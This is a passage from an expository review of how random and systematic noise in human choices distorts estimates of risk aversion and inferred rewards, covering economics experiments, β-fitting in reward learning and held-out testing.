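A person who has the study's overall estimated risk aversion and makes no mistakes would choose the safer gamble three times in the first list and six times in the second. With a lapse rate of 0.2, she would average 3.4 and 5.8 safe choices. The first list therefore makes her look more risk averse than she is, and the second makes her look less risk averse. If people with lower ability make more random choices, ability should correlate negatively with safe choices in the first list and positively in the second.

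Andersson and colleagues found that the correlation between ability and risk aversion changed sign between two experiments that used different lists of choices. After they excluded people who always chose the same side, the correlation was −0.073 among 1,756 people in the first experiment and 0.114 among 1,142 in the second. Among the 905 people in both samples, the correlations were −0.120 and 0.084. A stable link between ability and risk aversion would not change sign when the same people answered a different list. However, the correlations are small, and an increase of one standard deviation in ability changed the number of safe choices by only 0.14 to 0.2.

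People who find the task confusing may switch near the middle of the list, which pulls the count towards five, just as random answers do. In both cases, the number of safe choices partly reflects how the researchers built the list.

Andersson and colleagues also estimated risk aversion and noise together, using both lists. When the model assumed everyone was equally noisy, higher ability went with slightly lower risk aversion, but this was significant only at the 10% level. When noise could depend on ability, the estimate halved and was no longer significant, while higher ability clearly went with less noise. The change of sign between the lists is better evidence, since the first estimate was already weak.

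Allowing noise to vary can also reveal a relationship. Age seemed unrelated to risk aversion when the model assumed the same noise level for everyone. When noise could depend on age, older people made noisier choices but were less risk averse.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using some lists on which careful people switch early and others on which they switch late. Andersson and colleagues cite a study by Sousa that used six lists, three biased in each direction, and found no relationship between ability and risk aversion. They consider this only a partial solution and recommend modelling the noise as well.

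### Noise in the attitude itself

Variation in a person's attitude to risk can make her majority choice misleading, and it can also distort comparisons between people. Bhatia and Loomes (2016), in *Noisy Parameters in Risky Choice*, combine this variation with logistic noise. In one of their examples, a person chooses between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. She values a payoff x at x^α, so she is risk averse when α is below 1. With the logistic parameter β set to 1, she takes the gamble 43% of the time if α is fixed at 0.9. If α instead varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4, she takes it 53% of the time, even though the average α is still 0.9 and she is risk averse on 60% of occasions.

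At the low extreme, where α is 0.4, the sure payment is better by only 0.65, and she still gambles about a third of the time. At the high extreme, where α is 1.4, the gamble is better by 3.04, and she takes it 95% of the time. More variation in α therefore makes her look more willing to take risks.

This can reverse a comparison between two people. Suppose a man takes the gamble 52% of the time and a woman takes it 48% of the time. If their attitudes are equally variable, he is less risk averse. But if his attitude varies and hers does not, he may be more risk averse on average. Bhatia and Loomes note that many studies use choice frequencies to compare the risk preferences of men and women, people from different countries, or people with and without time pressure. They say these studies have not ruled out differences in noise, though they do not say the conclusions are wrong.

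### Anne, Bob and larger stakes

Estimating each person's noise along with her risk aversion might seem to solve the problem. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, show that the resulting model can still make implausible predictions, because of the formula it uses for utility. Economists often use a curve with constant relative risk aversion, known as CRRA:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

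A higher γ means more risk aversion. For a given γ, multiplying all payoffs by three does not change which gamble a person prefers.

Suppose an analyst estimates that Anne has a γ of 0.8 and Bob has a γ of 0.3, and that Anne's choices are less noisy. Both choose between a sure $14 and an even chance of $6 or $22. With normally distributed noise, the probability of taking the sure payment depends on its utility advantage divided by the standard deviation of the noise:

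| | Anne | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion γ | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.71 | 1 |
| Utility advantage of the sure $14 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Advantage divided by noise | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Chance of choosing the sure $14 | 64% | 63% |
| Advantage divided by noise at triple stakes | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chance of choosing the sure $42 | 68% | 77% |

At the original stakes, Anne chooses the sure payment slightly more often than Bob. At triple stakes, the model predicts that Bob will choose it much more often than Anne, even though she is more risk averse and less noisy. The order reverses once the stakes are about 16% above their original level. Tripling the payoffs multiplies utility differences by 3^0.2, or 1.25, for Anne and by 3^0.7, or 2.16, for Bob. In the model, larger stakes therefore do much more to make Bob choose carefully than they do for Anne.

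The estimates can also be misleading in the other direction. If the analyst saw only choices made at triple stakes, and those choices followed this model, she would estimate that Bob was more tolerant of risk, even though he took the sure payment more often.

If Anne and Bob have different noise levels, the reversal still happens, but at larger stakes. Multiplying the stakes by k multiplies the ratio of Bob's utility advantage to Anne's by k^0.5, which eventually exceeds any fixed ratio between their noise levels. Sung and Wincelberg prove that some reversal remains even if each person's noise has its own shape. Some reversal also remains if noise varies between pairs of gambles, provided that similar pairs have similar noise. With the other standard curve, constant absolute risk aversion, adding the same large enough sum to every payoff can cause a reversal.

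Their general condition concerns the second derivative u″, which measures how sharply utility curves. If A is more risk averse than B, reversals are unavoidable in these models exactly when the ratio

u_B″(x) / u_A″(x)

has no upper limit. For Bob and Anne, the ratio is 0.375 × √x, which keeps growing as payoffs rise.

Sung and Wincelberg propose utility families in which the ratio stays bounded. One kind is a weighted sum of two exponential or two power curves, with weights that differ from person to person. If Anne gives the more risk-averse curve a weight of 3/4 and Bob gives it 1/4, the ratio always lies between 1/3 and 3. They also propose equicautious HARA utilities, a family that includes ln(x + t), where people with a smaller t are more risk averse. As payoffs grow, the ratio for two people with different values of t approaches 1. Reversals can still happen with these utilities if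 the more risk-averse person is much noisier, but the utility formula no longer guarantees them.

Andersson and colleagues also used CRRA, but divided each utility difference by the gap between the utilities of the best and worst outcomes in the pair. If all the payoffs triple, the difference and the gap grow by the same factor, so the choice probabilities stay the same. This correction, called contextual utility, prevents reversals among gambles that share the same three possible outcomes. According to earlier work that Sung and Wincelberg cite, reversals can still occur with more than three outcomes, and each pair in the Danish lists had four.

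Sung and Wincelberg cite Keffert and Schweizer, who consider it too strict to require that a model rule out reversals and propose a weaker requirement. An experiment by Bruner provides some evidence for the stricter requirement, since more risk-averse people chose the riskier of two gambles with the same average payoff less often. At a minimum, an analyst who ranks people by estimated risk aversion should check whether the ranking holds at other stakes.

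### Choices and stated values

Noise can also make a person's preferences seem to depend on how researchers ask about them. A researcher can offer a choice between a sure $14 and a gamble, or ask what sure amount would be as good as the gamble. An answer below $14 suggests that the person prefers the sure payment. Since experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971, researchers have often found that people look more risk averse in their choices than in their stated values. Some concluded that people have no stable preferences, and others that one of the methods is biased.

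O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that stable preferences can produce different answers if one way of asking is noisier than another. Suppose a gamble is worth $16 to a woman, and her noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $2 in valuations. She chooses a sure $14 over the gamble 31% of the time, but states a value below $14 only 16% of the time, so she seems more risk averse when choosing. If the gamble were worth only $12 to her, the figures would be 69% and 84%, and she would seem less risk averse when choosing. In both cases, her choices are closer to an even split than her valuations because they are noisier.

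O'Donoghue and colleagues work out which pairs of percentages are consistent with stable preferences. If both kinds of noise are symmetric, one person's two percentages must be on the same side of 50%. In a group, some people may be noisier in choices and others in valuations, so the group's percentages can differ by up to 50 points. If preferences and noise are jointly normal, the group's percentages must also be on the same side of 50%. Under that assumption, stable preferences could produce 60% and 95%, but not 55% and 45%.

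They applied this strict version to two collections of experiments. In both, roughly 70% to 80% of the experiments showed the familiar pattern of more risk aversion in choices than in valuations. Of 323 experiments from earlier studies, 45% fell outside the region that stable preferences allow, but only 20% did so by more than sampling error could explain. Of 424 experiments in which the same people made choices and gave valuations, 23% fell outside the region and 12% did so significantly. A gap between choices and valuations is therefore poor evidence of unstable preferences unless the analyst has reason to think both methods are equally noisy.

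These results are not strong evidence of stability either, because the region covers half of all possible pairs of percentages. Linking each person's choice to their own valuation gives a more powerful test. Suppose the gamble is worth $16 to people on average, and both their true values and the noise in their valuations have standard deviations of $3. If a man states a value of $10, his true value is probably higher, with a best estimate of $13, because low answers tend to come partly from noise. If his choices also have a noise standard deviation of $3, he would take a sure $12 over the gamble only 39% of the time, although his stated value implies that he prefers the $12. Researchers can use the model to predict how often such contradictions should occur if preferences are stable, then compare that prediction with the data.

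O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted the experiments with linked data into 84 groupings and estimated a model with independent, normally distributed preferences and noise. They rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groupings, although some of these rejections may have occurred because the distributions are not normal. The deviations also did not match the familiar pattern. Choices showed more risk aversion than valuations in about half the groupings and less in the other half. Choices tended to show more risk aversion when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and valuations tended to show more when the gamble had three outcomes. Neither consistently showed more when people compared two gambles with two outcomes each.

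If each person made many repeated choices and valuations, researchers could check without assuming normality whether each person's two percentages were on the same side of 50%. They must be if preferences are stable and the noise is symmetric.

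## Testing corrections where the true preferences are known

The most direct way to test a correction for noise is to compare the corrected estimate with the person's true preferences. Researchers can't observe a real person's preferences directly, so they create cases where they know the answer. They simulate a person whose preferences they specify, or they give a real person a goal, such as collecting points from red tiles, and ask her to choose accordingly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people to report their own preferences would be less reliable, because the researcher would have to make assumptions about the errors in those reports too.

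### Fitting β in a gridworld

Ghosal and colleagues used both approaches in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In their simulations, a person guides a robot across a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. A reward function gives each colour a number of points, which the algorithm infers from the person's feedback. The person can demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or stop the robot partway along one. The squares of the four numbers add up to one. This fixes the size of the rewards, so β = 1 is an assumption about noise and not just a choice of unit. A set of 1,000 candidates covers the possible reward functions.

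To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues gave the simulated person four randomly chosen reward functions, which they also gave to the algorithm, and collected five responses based on each. They chose the β that made these responses most likely. The simulated person then gave five responses based on another reward function, which the researchers withheld from the algorithm. The algorithm inferred this function from the responses three times, once each with the fitted β, a default β of 1 and the true β.

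They scored each result by its regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that the robot misses:

regret = 1 − (points earned − points from random behaviour) / (best possible points − points from random behaviour)

The robot plans its route using the inferred reward, but the true reward determines its points. If random behaviour earns 2 points, the best route earns 10 and the robot's route earns 8, the regret is 0.25.

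The fitted β did about as well as the true one. When the simulated person was very noisy, both led to much lower regret than the default. The average error in the fitted β was only 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the type of feedback. Real people's β would be harder to estimate, since these simulated people followed the logistic rule exactly.

The default did badly when it was higher than the true β, but caused little extra regret when it was lower. Underestimating β still made the inferred rewards less accurate, as Ghosal and colleagues found by measuring the squared error in the four numbers. They attribute this to different reward functions leading to the same behaviour. The averaging may also contribute, because the algorithm reports the probability-weighted average of the candidates. A low β spreads the probability over more of them, which makes the average shorter. An estimate with the right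 proportions that is 40% too small leads to the same route as the truth, but has a squared error of 0.16. Underestimating β is therefore less safe for someone who needs the sizes of preferences and not just a good decision.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

If the assumed β is too high, the algorithm treats mistakes as strong evidence. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to the true reward and a rival. In one pair of routes, the first is better by 4 under the true reward, while the two are equal under the rival. In each of three other pairs, one route is better by 1 under the true reward and the other is better by 1 under the rival. A person with a β of 0.25 picks the route that is worse under the true reward in the first pair, which she would do 27% of the time, and the better one in the other three. The table shows the resulting probability of the true reward, with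 and without that mistake.

| Assumed β | One mistake | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 76% |
| 1 | 42% | 98% |
| 2 | 21% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 4% | Over 99.9% |

If the algorithm assumes a β of 0.1, it is less confident than it could be but still favours the true reward in both cases. If it assumes a β of 1 or more, one mistake outweighs three good choices, because a person that consistent would almost never make such a large mistake.

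Ghosal and colleagues support this explanation with three propositions. Proposition 1 is that if a person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any assumed β of zero or more, meaning that no other reward makes her choices more probable. Of the three, this result is the most reassuring for anyone who underestimates β.

The proposition is false unless the candidate rewards are restricted. Suppose a person prefers A to B by 1 and chooses A. At an assumed β of 1, the true reward gives this choice a probability of 73%, but a reward with a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Larger differences raise the probability further, so if any reward is allowed, no maximum exists. The proposition holds at β = 0, but only because every reward then fits equally well.

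The proof has two gaps. It assumes that the true reward values the chosen option at least as highly as any other candidate reward does. An optimal person picks the option that is best under her own reward, but a different reward may value that option even more. The proof also drops the denominator of the choice rule, even though it depends on the reward. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) shows in simulations that the accuracy of the inferred reward depends on how an algorithm approximates this denominator.

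The proposition still fails if the length of the reward is fixed, as it is in Ghosal and colleagues' work. Suppose there are two colours, and the true reward is 1 for red and 0 for blue. Route A crosses three more red tiles and four fewer blue tiles than route B, so it is better by 3, and the person chooses it. A rival reward of 0.6 for red and −0.8 for blue has the same length but favours A by 5. At β = 1, her choice has a probability of 95% under the true reward and 99% under the rival. Repeating the question would only strengthen the case for the rival, and using the rival would then mean wrongly rejecting a route with one more red tile and one more blue tile.

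The proposition does hold if all the candidates that favour the chosen options favour them by the same amounts, for example if the difference can only be +1 or −1. Varied questions also help. If the differences between routes point evenly in all directions, then with enough answers from a perfect chooser, the best-fitting reward of fixed length is the true one at any assumed β above zero. This may partly explain why underestimating β did so little harm in the simulations, which used randomly chosen questions.

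When a person picks the better of two options, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at least 50% at any assumed β. No rival reward can give it more than 100%, so one correct choice can at most halve the odds of the true reward against a rival. There is no such limit when the person picks the worse option, and the odds fall further as the assumed β increases.

According to Proposition 2, the algorithm becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. The proof covers only β = 0 and the limit as β grows without bound, and confidence can rise and fall in between. Suppose two equally likely rewards both favour A, one by 0.1 and the other by 10, and the person chooses A. The probability of the second reward is 50% at β = 0, rises to 66% at β = 1, and returns to almost exactly 50% at β = 100, where both rewards predict the choice with near certainty. If every candidate reward has an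 exact opposite that was equally likely before the comparison, as on the full sphere of fixed-length rewards, confidence after one comparison never falls as β rises. The proposition is therefore a good guide to these experiments, although it does not hold in general.

The proof of Proposition 3 establishes a ceiling on the probability that the true reward gives to a mistaken choice, and this ceiling falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The proposition is worded as if the probability itself fell exponentially. With two options, the probability always falls, but with three it can rise first. If the options are worth 10, 9 and 0, the probability of choosing the second-best one rises from 33% at β = 0 to 42% at β = 0.2, then drops to 27% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. The practical warning still holds, because at a high enough β, the true reward makes any mistake look nearly impossible.

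### When the errors are systematic

A real person's mistakes may come from a bias that no value of β describes correctly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three such biases. Short-sighted people give too little weight to later rewards. People with an extremal bias focus on the most intense moment of a route instead of its total reward. Optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes. To model this, the simulation multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(τ × its value) and rescales, with a positive τ for optimists and a negative τ for pessimists. If two outcomes worth 1 and 0 are equally likely, an optimist with τ = 1 gives the better one a 73% chance, and one with τ = 40 is practically certain of it.

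Each simulated person also had ordinary noise with a β of 1, so the default β was correct for the noise but did not account for the bias. For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret when people were short-sighted or had the extremal bias. When they had both biases, the average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Fitting β also helped with the same two biases in a simulation of driving on a three-lane road. Fitting made no real difference for optimism, and the improvement was slight and not significant for short-sighted people who stopped the robot partway.

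Much of the benefit of fitting β seems to come from not overestimating it. A short-sighted person often misses the best route, and in a model without short-sightedness, those misses count as noise and lower the fitted β. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default β to 0.5, its performance on short-sighted demonstrations came closer to that of the fitted β. Raising the default to 5 made performance worse.

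They also looked for ways to predict whether fitting β would work. They checked whether the fitted β stayed about the same across reward functions, since a value measured on known rewards has to carry over to the unknown one. It was stable for short-sighted people and much less stable for optimists. They also checked how well the logistic rule could reproduce the biased behaviour. When the optimism or pessimism was extreme, the rule could not reproduce the behaviour well with any candidate reward.

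For very short-sighted people, who discounted each further step by 90%, the fitted β did worse than the correct model even though β was stable and the rule fitted closely. All the candidates explained the behaviour about equally well, so the algorithm could not identify the true one. A good fit to someone's choices is therefore weak evidence that the inferred preferences are right.

Correcting for optimism may require modeling what people believe. A person who thinks a risky route is safe will choose it more often, and lowering β would model those choices as careless. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people with the same goal, only one of whom believes that a robot can move through walls. The choice model includes what each person expects to happen after the part of the route they see, and the algorithm can recover the true reward even when those expectations are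 false.

### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues tested how much worse an algorithm infers preferences when it treats biased people as merely noisy. They generated 20 small random environments, each with ten states, two possible actions and 64 candidate rewards. Each simulated person had one of eight irrationalities, including noise, optimism, loss aversion and several kinds of short-sightedness. For each person, they inferred the reward once with the correct model and once with the logistic rule at β = 10. They scored the results by log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the algorithm gave the true reward.

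Assuming the wrong type of irrationality increased the log loss far more than the irrationality itself did. With the correct model, the loss differed only modestly between types by comparison. With the logistic rule, it could be higher than if the algorithm had ignored the person's behaviour, which gives a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16, if all 64 rewards are equally likely at first. A loss above that level means the algorithm has, on average, moved probability away from the true reward.

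In one of their gridworld examples, a person who looks only four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for her to notice. The logistic rule assumes that she considered both, so the algorithm infers that the distant reward can't be much more valuable to her.

These results look less favourable to the logistic rule than those of Ghosal and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 instead of fitting it to each person, and their simulated people had no random noise unless noise was the irrationality being tested. Some of the error may therefore come from an overestimated β rather than from assuming the wrong type of bias. Log loss also increases with misplaced confidence, whereas regret increases only if that confidence leads to a worse route. The gap that Ghosal and colleagues often found between a fitted β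 and a correct model of the bias is better evidence of how much error comes from assuming the wrong type of bias after β has been corrected.

An approximate model of the bias can still be useful. In many cases, Chan and colleagues got much better results by assuming the right type of irrationality with the wrong strength than by assuming noise. They also tested models of two kinds of short-sightedness, one in which people discount the future too steeply and one in which they ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps. Each model did better than the logistic rule when applied to people with the other kind of short-sightedness.

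When the model is correct, irrational behaviour can reveal more about preferences than rational behaviour. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver with one of four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so observing her reduced the log loss for inferring her reward by only 0.004, from 1.386. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so observing her reduced the log loss by 0.696. Random noise can also help. If someone always picks the option she prefers, her choices don't show how strongly she prefers it, but if she sometimes errs and β is known, her error rate does. These gains require a precise model of the person's errors, which is rarely available for real people.

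### Choosing which questions to ask

Underestimating β is riskier when an algorithm also uses it to choose questions. Such an algorithm asks the question that it calculates would most reduce its uncertainty. If it underestimates how reliably people answer a certain type of question, it may never ask that type.

Suppose a preference difference is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A comparison answered with a β of 10 provides almost the full bit of information needed to determine which it is. If we assume a β of 1, we calculate that the comparison provides only 0.16 bits, so a demonstration equivalent to ten such choices seems more informative. But if people demonstrate with a β of 0.1, those ten choices together provide less than 0.02 bits.

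Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with these β values for comparisons and demonstrations, and a β of 1 for stopping the robot. They tested the correct β against the default of 1, separately for choosing questions and for interpreting the answers. Using the correct β to choose questions mattered most. When they instead assumed a β of 10 for people whose true values were between 0.1 and 1, and whose demonstrations were their most reliable answers, using the correct β to interpret the answers mattered more.

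Even when people are equally consistent in every kind of feedback, the best kind to ask for can also depend on β. Demonstrations provided more information when β was high, and comparisons when it was low. A person demonstrating a route can choose among many options, including some that reveal little about her preferences, and she picks those more often as her noise increases. A comparison can leave those options out. Starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, a common approach in robotics, may therefore be a poor choice for very noisy people.

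Other simulations suggest that small errors in β may have little effect on the choice of questions. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that selects both questions and teachers. Adding random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3 to each teacher's β during selection had little effect on the method's performance. These errors all overestimated β, so the test does not show whether underestimating it would lead the method to ignore a reliable type of feedback.

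A robot can also ask for feedback on something the person may have overlooked. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β, which describes how much attention the person paid to that feature. If a feature seems to have little influence on her demonstrations, she may have ignored it or not care about it. To tell which, the robot asks for new demonstrations in which she attends to that feature. The method assumes that her attention changes between the two sets while her preferences stay the same.

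### A test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested a fitted β on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person saw the points for each colour and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the robot move six steps a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person did not press a key in time. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour.

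The researchers inferred each reward function using a β fitted to the same person's responses to the other four, so that β was not tested on the data used to fit it. Across the resulting 35 trials, the fitted β gave significantly better results than the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the algorithm chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001).

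The pattern fits the simulations, since correcting for noise helped where people were noisy. However, the 35 trials came from seven people, so they are not independent observations. The study also measured how well people carried out an assigned goal, and their noise may differ when they choose for themselves.

### Newer tests, including language-model rewards

These are early results from small environments, and a reward with four numbers is much simpler than people's preferences between chatbot answers. Horter and colleagues ran a larger test with known answers in 2026. They used questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, and trained a language model on simulated labels that favored the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. On the larger of their two data sets, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. Training reduced this to about 1.7%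 when β was fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or chosen at random for each comparison. When β was instead lowered for labels that seemed more biased to another language model, the trained model answered correctly 67.6% of the time.

Every fixed β predictably failed because no single positive β can reverse a majority of labels. With three biased labels for each correct one, the reward model ranks the correct answer higher only if the correct label's β is more than three times that of the biased labels. An analyst therefore needs separate evidence about which labels are biased. In this test, the researchers used the judging model, and corrected judgments that pointed the wrong way using 20 examples of each bias with known answers. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for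 the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time.

Other recent work also moves away from a single β. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for the likely reliability of each answer, and reports that the resulting models give more weight to factual accuracy. This is probably an improvement, but it is less direct evidence than a comparison with a known reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that giving each labeller one β is common but ignores differences between contexts.

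*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates rewards together with a β that depends on labellers' characteristics. Part of the formula for β has to be fixed in advance to separate β from the rewards. The proof that the method converges to the true values assumes that the method starts reasonably close to them. Simulations can test the method from starting points at known distances from the true values, but with real labellers nobody knows that distance.

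Noise that depends on the options is a harder test for corrections. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds errors linked to features of the options in simulated robot-control tasks, and existing methods for removing noise often fail to detect them. *CleanRM* (2026) reports that such methods can also give biased results for language models when the error rate varies between comparisons. It proposes using a small set of clean labels to correct the rest, and reports more accurate rewards.

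Tests on people lag behind tests in simulation. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still used simulated noise, based partly on the work of Ghosal and colleagues, and called for studies with human participants to find realistic noise levels for each type of feedback.

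## Testing corrected estimates on held-out data

Researchers who simulate a person can compare an estimate with the preferences they programmed in. When they study real people, they usually have only noisy choices to compare it with. They can fit each model to some of those choices and test how well it predicts the rest, but a correction that improves the predictions does not necessarily bring the estimates closer to what people prefer.

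### Two targets

A model can be used to predict a person's next choice or to estimate the preference behind it. The tea drinker chooses tea 80% of the time, so a forecast for tomorrow morning should give coffee a 20% chance. A friend buying her a present wants to know which drink she prefers, and her occasional coffees matter only as evidence of that preference.

The error in an estimate of a person's true preferences can be measured in two ways. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, assume that a person values an option by a weighted sum of its features, with weights that add up to one. They measure how often the estimated and true weights rank a new pair of options differently, and also the distance between the two sets of weights. Both measures compare the estimate with the person's true preferences, whereas an ordinary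 held-out test compares it with her noisy answers.

A model can do perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second. Ge and colleagues prove this with pairs in which one option is better on every feature. Suppose a shopper only compares kettles where one is both quieter and faster. If she makes no mistakes, she always picks that one, so any positive weights on quietness and speed predict her choices perfectly. These weights would all score 100% on held-out pairs of the same kind, and the analyst still wouldn't know which kettle she would choose if the quieter one were slower.

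Noise can help here, because her error rate depends on how much better one kettle is than the other. Suppose one kettle is better by 1 on quietness and by 3 on speed, and she picks it 88% of the time, for log-odds of 2. At β = 1, the difference in value is 2, so quietness and speed each have a weight of 0.5. At β = 2, the difference is 1, so she cares only about quietness. The weights inferred from this pair depend entirely on β because, as Ge and colleagues point out, the extra information comes from the assumed noise model.

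Ge and colleagues also prove that, with logistic or normal noise, no method of learning which option is better is efficient for every possible collection of pairs. The proof uses pairs so close in value that the answers are almost random. Mistakes on such pairs matter little, since a person hardly cares which of the two options she gets. The results are better when the pairs are more varied, or when the analyst can choose the questions and repeat each one until there is a clear majority.

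### What held-out choices can test

If the tea drinker's true chance of choosing tea is 80%, the best guess is tea every morning, so no model can exceed 80% accuracy. Log loss also has a limit. It is lowest when the model predicts exactly 80%:

−0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.500

The table compares four models of her choices.

| Preference difference | β | Predicted chance of tea | Accuracy | Log loss |
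|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.500 |
| 2.77 | 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 0.500 |
| 2.77 | 1 | 94% | 80% | 0.615 |
| 0.69 | 1 | 67% | 80% | 0.544 |

Accuracy is the same in every row because all four models favour tea. Log loss is higher in the last two rows, where the product of β and the preference difference is wrong. It is the same in the first two rows, which differ only by a rescaling that leaves the product unchanged. No number of held-out choices could test such a rescaling, because choices determine only the product.

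Lapses are testable because they change the predicted probabilities. Suppose a person ranks five drinks and picks each one over the next 80% of the time. Without lapses, log-odds add along the chain, so she should pick the top drink over the bottom one 99.6% of the time. With a lapse rate of 0.1, she should pick it 94.9% of the time. If the lapses are real, the expected difference in log loss between the two models reaches twice its standard error after about 180 held-out choices between those two drinks. For drinks two places apart, the predictions are 94.1% and 91.5%, and the same test takes about 1,700 choices. Easy choices are therefore more useful as held-out data for detecting lapses.

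Held-out choices can also show whether people differ in how consistently they choose. If Ana picks tea 95% of the time and Ben picks it 65% of the time, a model that predicts 80% for both has a log loss of 0.500, while a model with a separate prediction for each has a log loss of 0.423. The lower loss shows that they differ, though Ana may choose more carefully or like tea more.

An analyst can detect that noise differs between pairs by testing the model on pairs left out of the fit. A single β predicts that the tea drinker picks tea over juice 89% of the time. If she actually does so 70% of the time, the log loss on that pair is 0.742, worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50%. The analyst can then reject a single β. A model in which every pair has its own unrestricted β makes no prediction for a new pair, so this test works only for models that relate noise to features of the pair, such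 as the length of the texts.

Held-out testing also won't reveal a bias that affects the held-out choices as much as the training data. If the tea tin is always in front, a model that attributes the effect of its position to a liking for tea will still predict the held-out choices very well.

### How high a score could be

Real data mix easy and hard choices. If choices split 95 to 5 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, the highest possible accuracy is 77.5%, so a model that is right 76% of the time has little left to gain. Analysts can estimate this ceiling from repeated choices, but it is easy to get wrong. The rate at which people repeat their own answers underestimates the ceiling, since the tea drinker agrees with her previous answer only 68% of the time. With few repeats, the average majority share overestimates it. For example, someone who chooses at random 12 times will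 favour one option by 61% to 39% on average.

Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, used repeated choices to argue that some models predict risky choices implausibly well. Over three weeks, 58 people chose between a risky and a safe option in 60 problems. Each person saw half the problems twice, at least a week apart. Across problems, the share of people who took the risk correlated at about 0.85 between the two sessions. Some published models match the data they predict more closely than that, and Sifar and Srivastava call this precision illusory.

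That benchmark seems too strict, because both sessions contain noise. If the noise is independent and equally large in each, a model that predicted the true shares exactly would have a correlation of about √0.85, or 0.92, with either session. Their other result is more convincing. They fitted the winning model from a prediction tournament to one session and tested it on the other. Its correlation fell by about 10%, and its squared error more than doubled. Testing the model on held-out choices from the same session would not have revealed this loss of accuracy.

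### Designs that test more

To learn more than this, the analyst needs test data that differ from the training data in a relevant way. New pairs of options test whether the estimated values predict other choices. New stakes also test the utility formula. For example, the model of Anne and Bob predicts that Bob will choose the sure payment more often than Anne once the stakes triple, which an experimenter could test by offering them the larger payoffs.

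An analyst can also train on hurried choices and test on choices the same people made with more time. If extra time only raises β, all the log-odds should grow by the same factor and no majority should reverse. Suppose hurried readers pick the longer of two answers 60% of the time, but pick the shorter one 70% of the time after checking both. No change in a positive β can explain this. Either something other than preference led them to pick longer answers when hurried, or checking changed what they wanted. Careful choices are a good standard only if the analyst can rule out the second explanation.

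Valuations can be used to test estimated ratios between preferences. In the Danish study of route choices, the estimated value of travel time depended heavily on the assumed noise, so asking travellers what they would pay for a faster journey could help decide between the assumptions. But valuations are noisy too, and O'Donoghue and colleagues often could not reconcile them with the same people's choices. A mismatch with the corrected estimates may therefore come from the valuations rather than the correction.

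Tasks with known answers, such as the seven-person test of a fitted β, avoid this uncertainty, but people may make different errors when they choose for themselves.

### Response times and new choices

Studies of response times provide some of the best evidence that information about noise can improve predictions for new pairs. Many use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until the total reaches +a for one option or −a for the other. The evidence drifts at a speed d, which equals the preference difference, and random jitter pushes it up and down. In this model:

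log-odds = 2 × a × d

average choice / average time = d / a

In the second equation, a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. The threshold a measures how cautious the person is, and 2a plays the role of β. Suppose Ana and Ben both choose tea 80% of the time, but Ana takes one second on average and Ben takes four. Their log-odds are the same, but d/a is four times as large for Ana, so her preference for tea must be twice as strong as Ben's and he must be twice as cautious as she is. Their choices alone could not separate strength of preference from caution.

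The separation requires the analyst to assume that the jitter is the same for both people and to subtract the time they spend reading and clicking. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the model to reward learning. It argues that choices alone are not always enough for a model to adapt to a new person's rewards, and that adding response times solves the problem.

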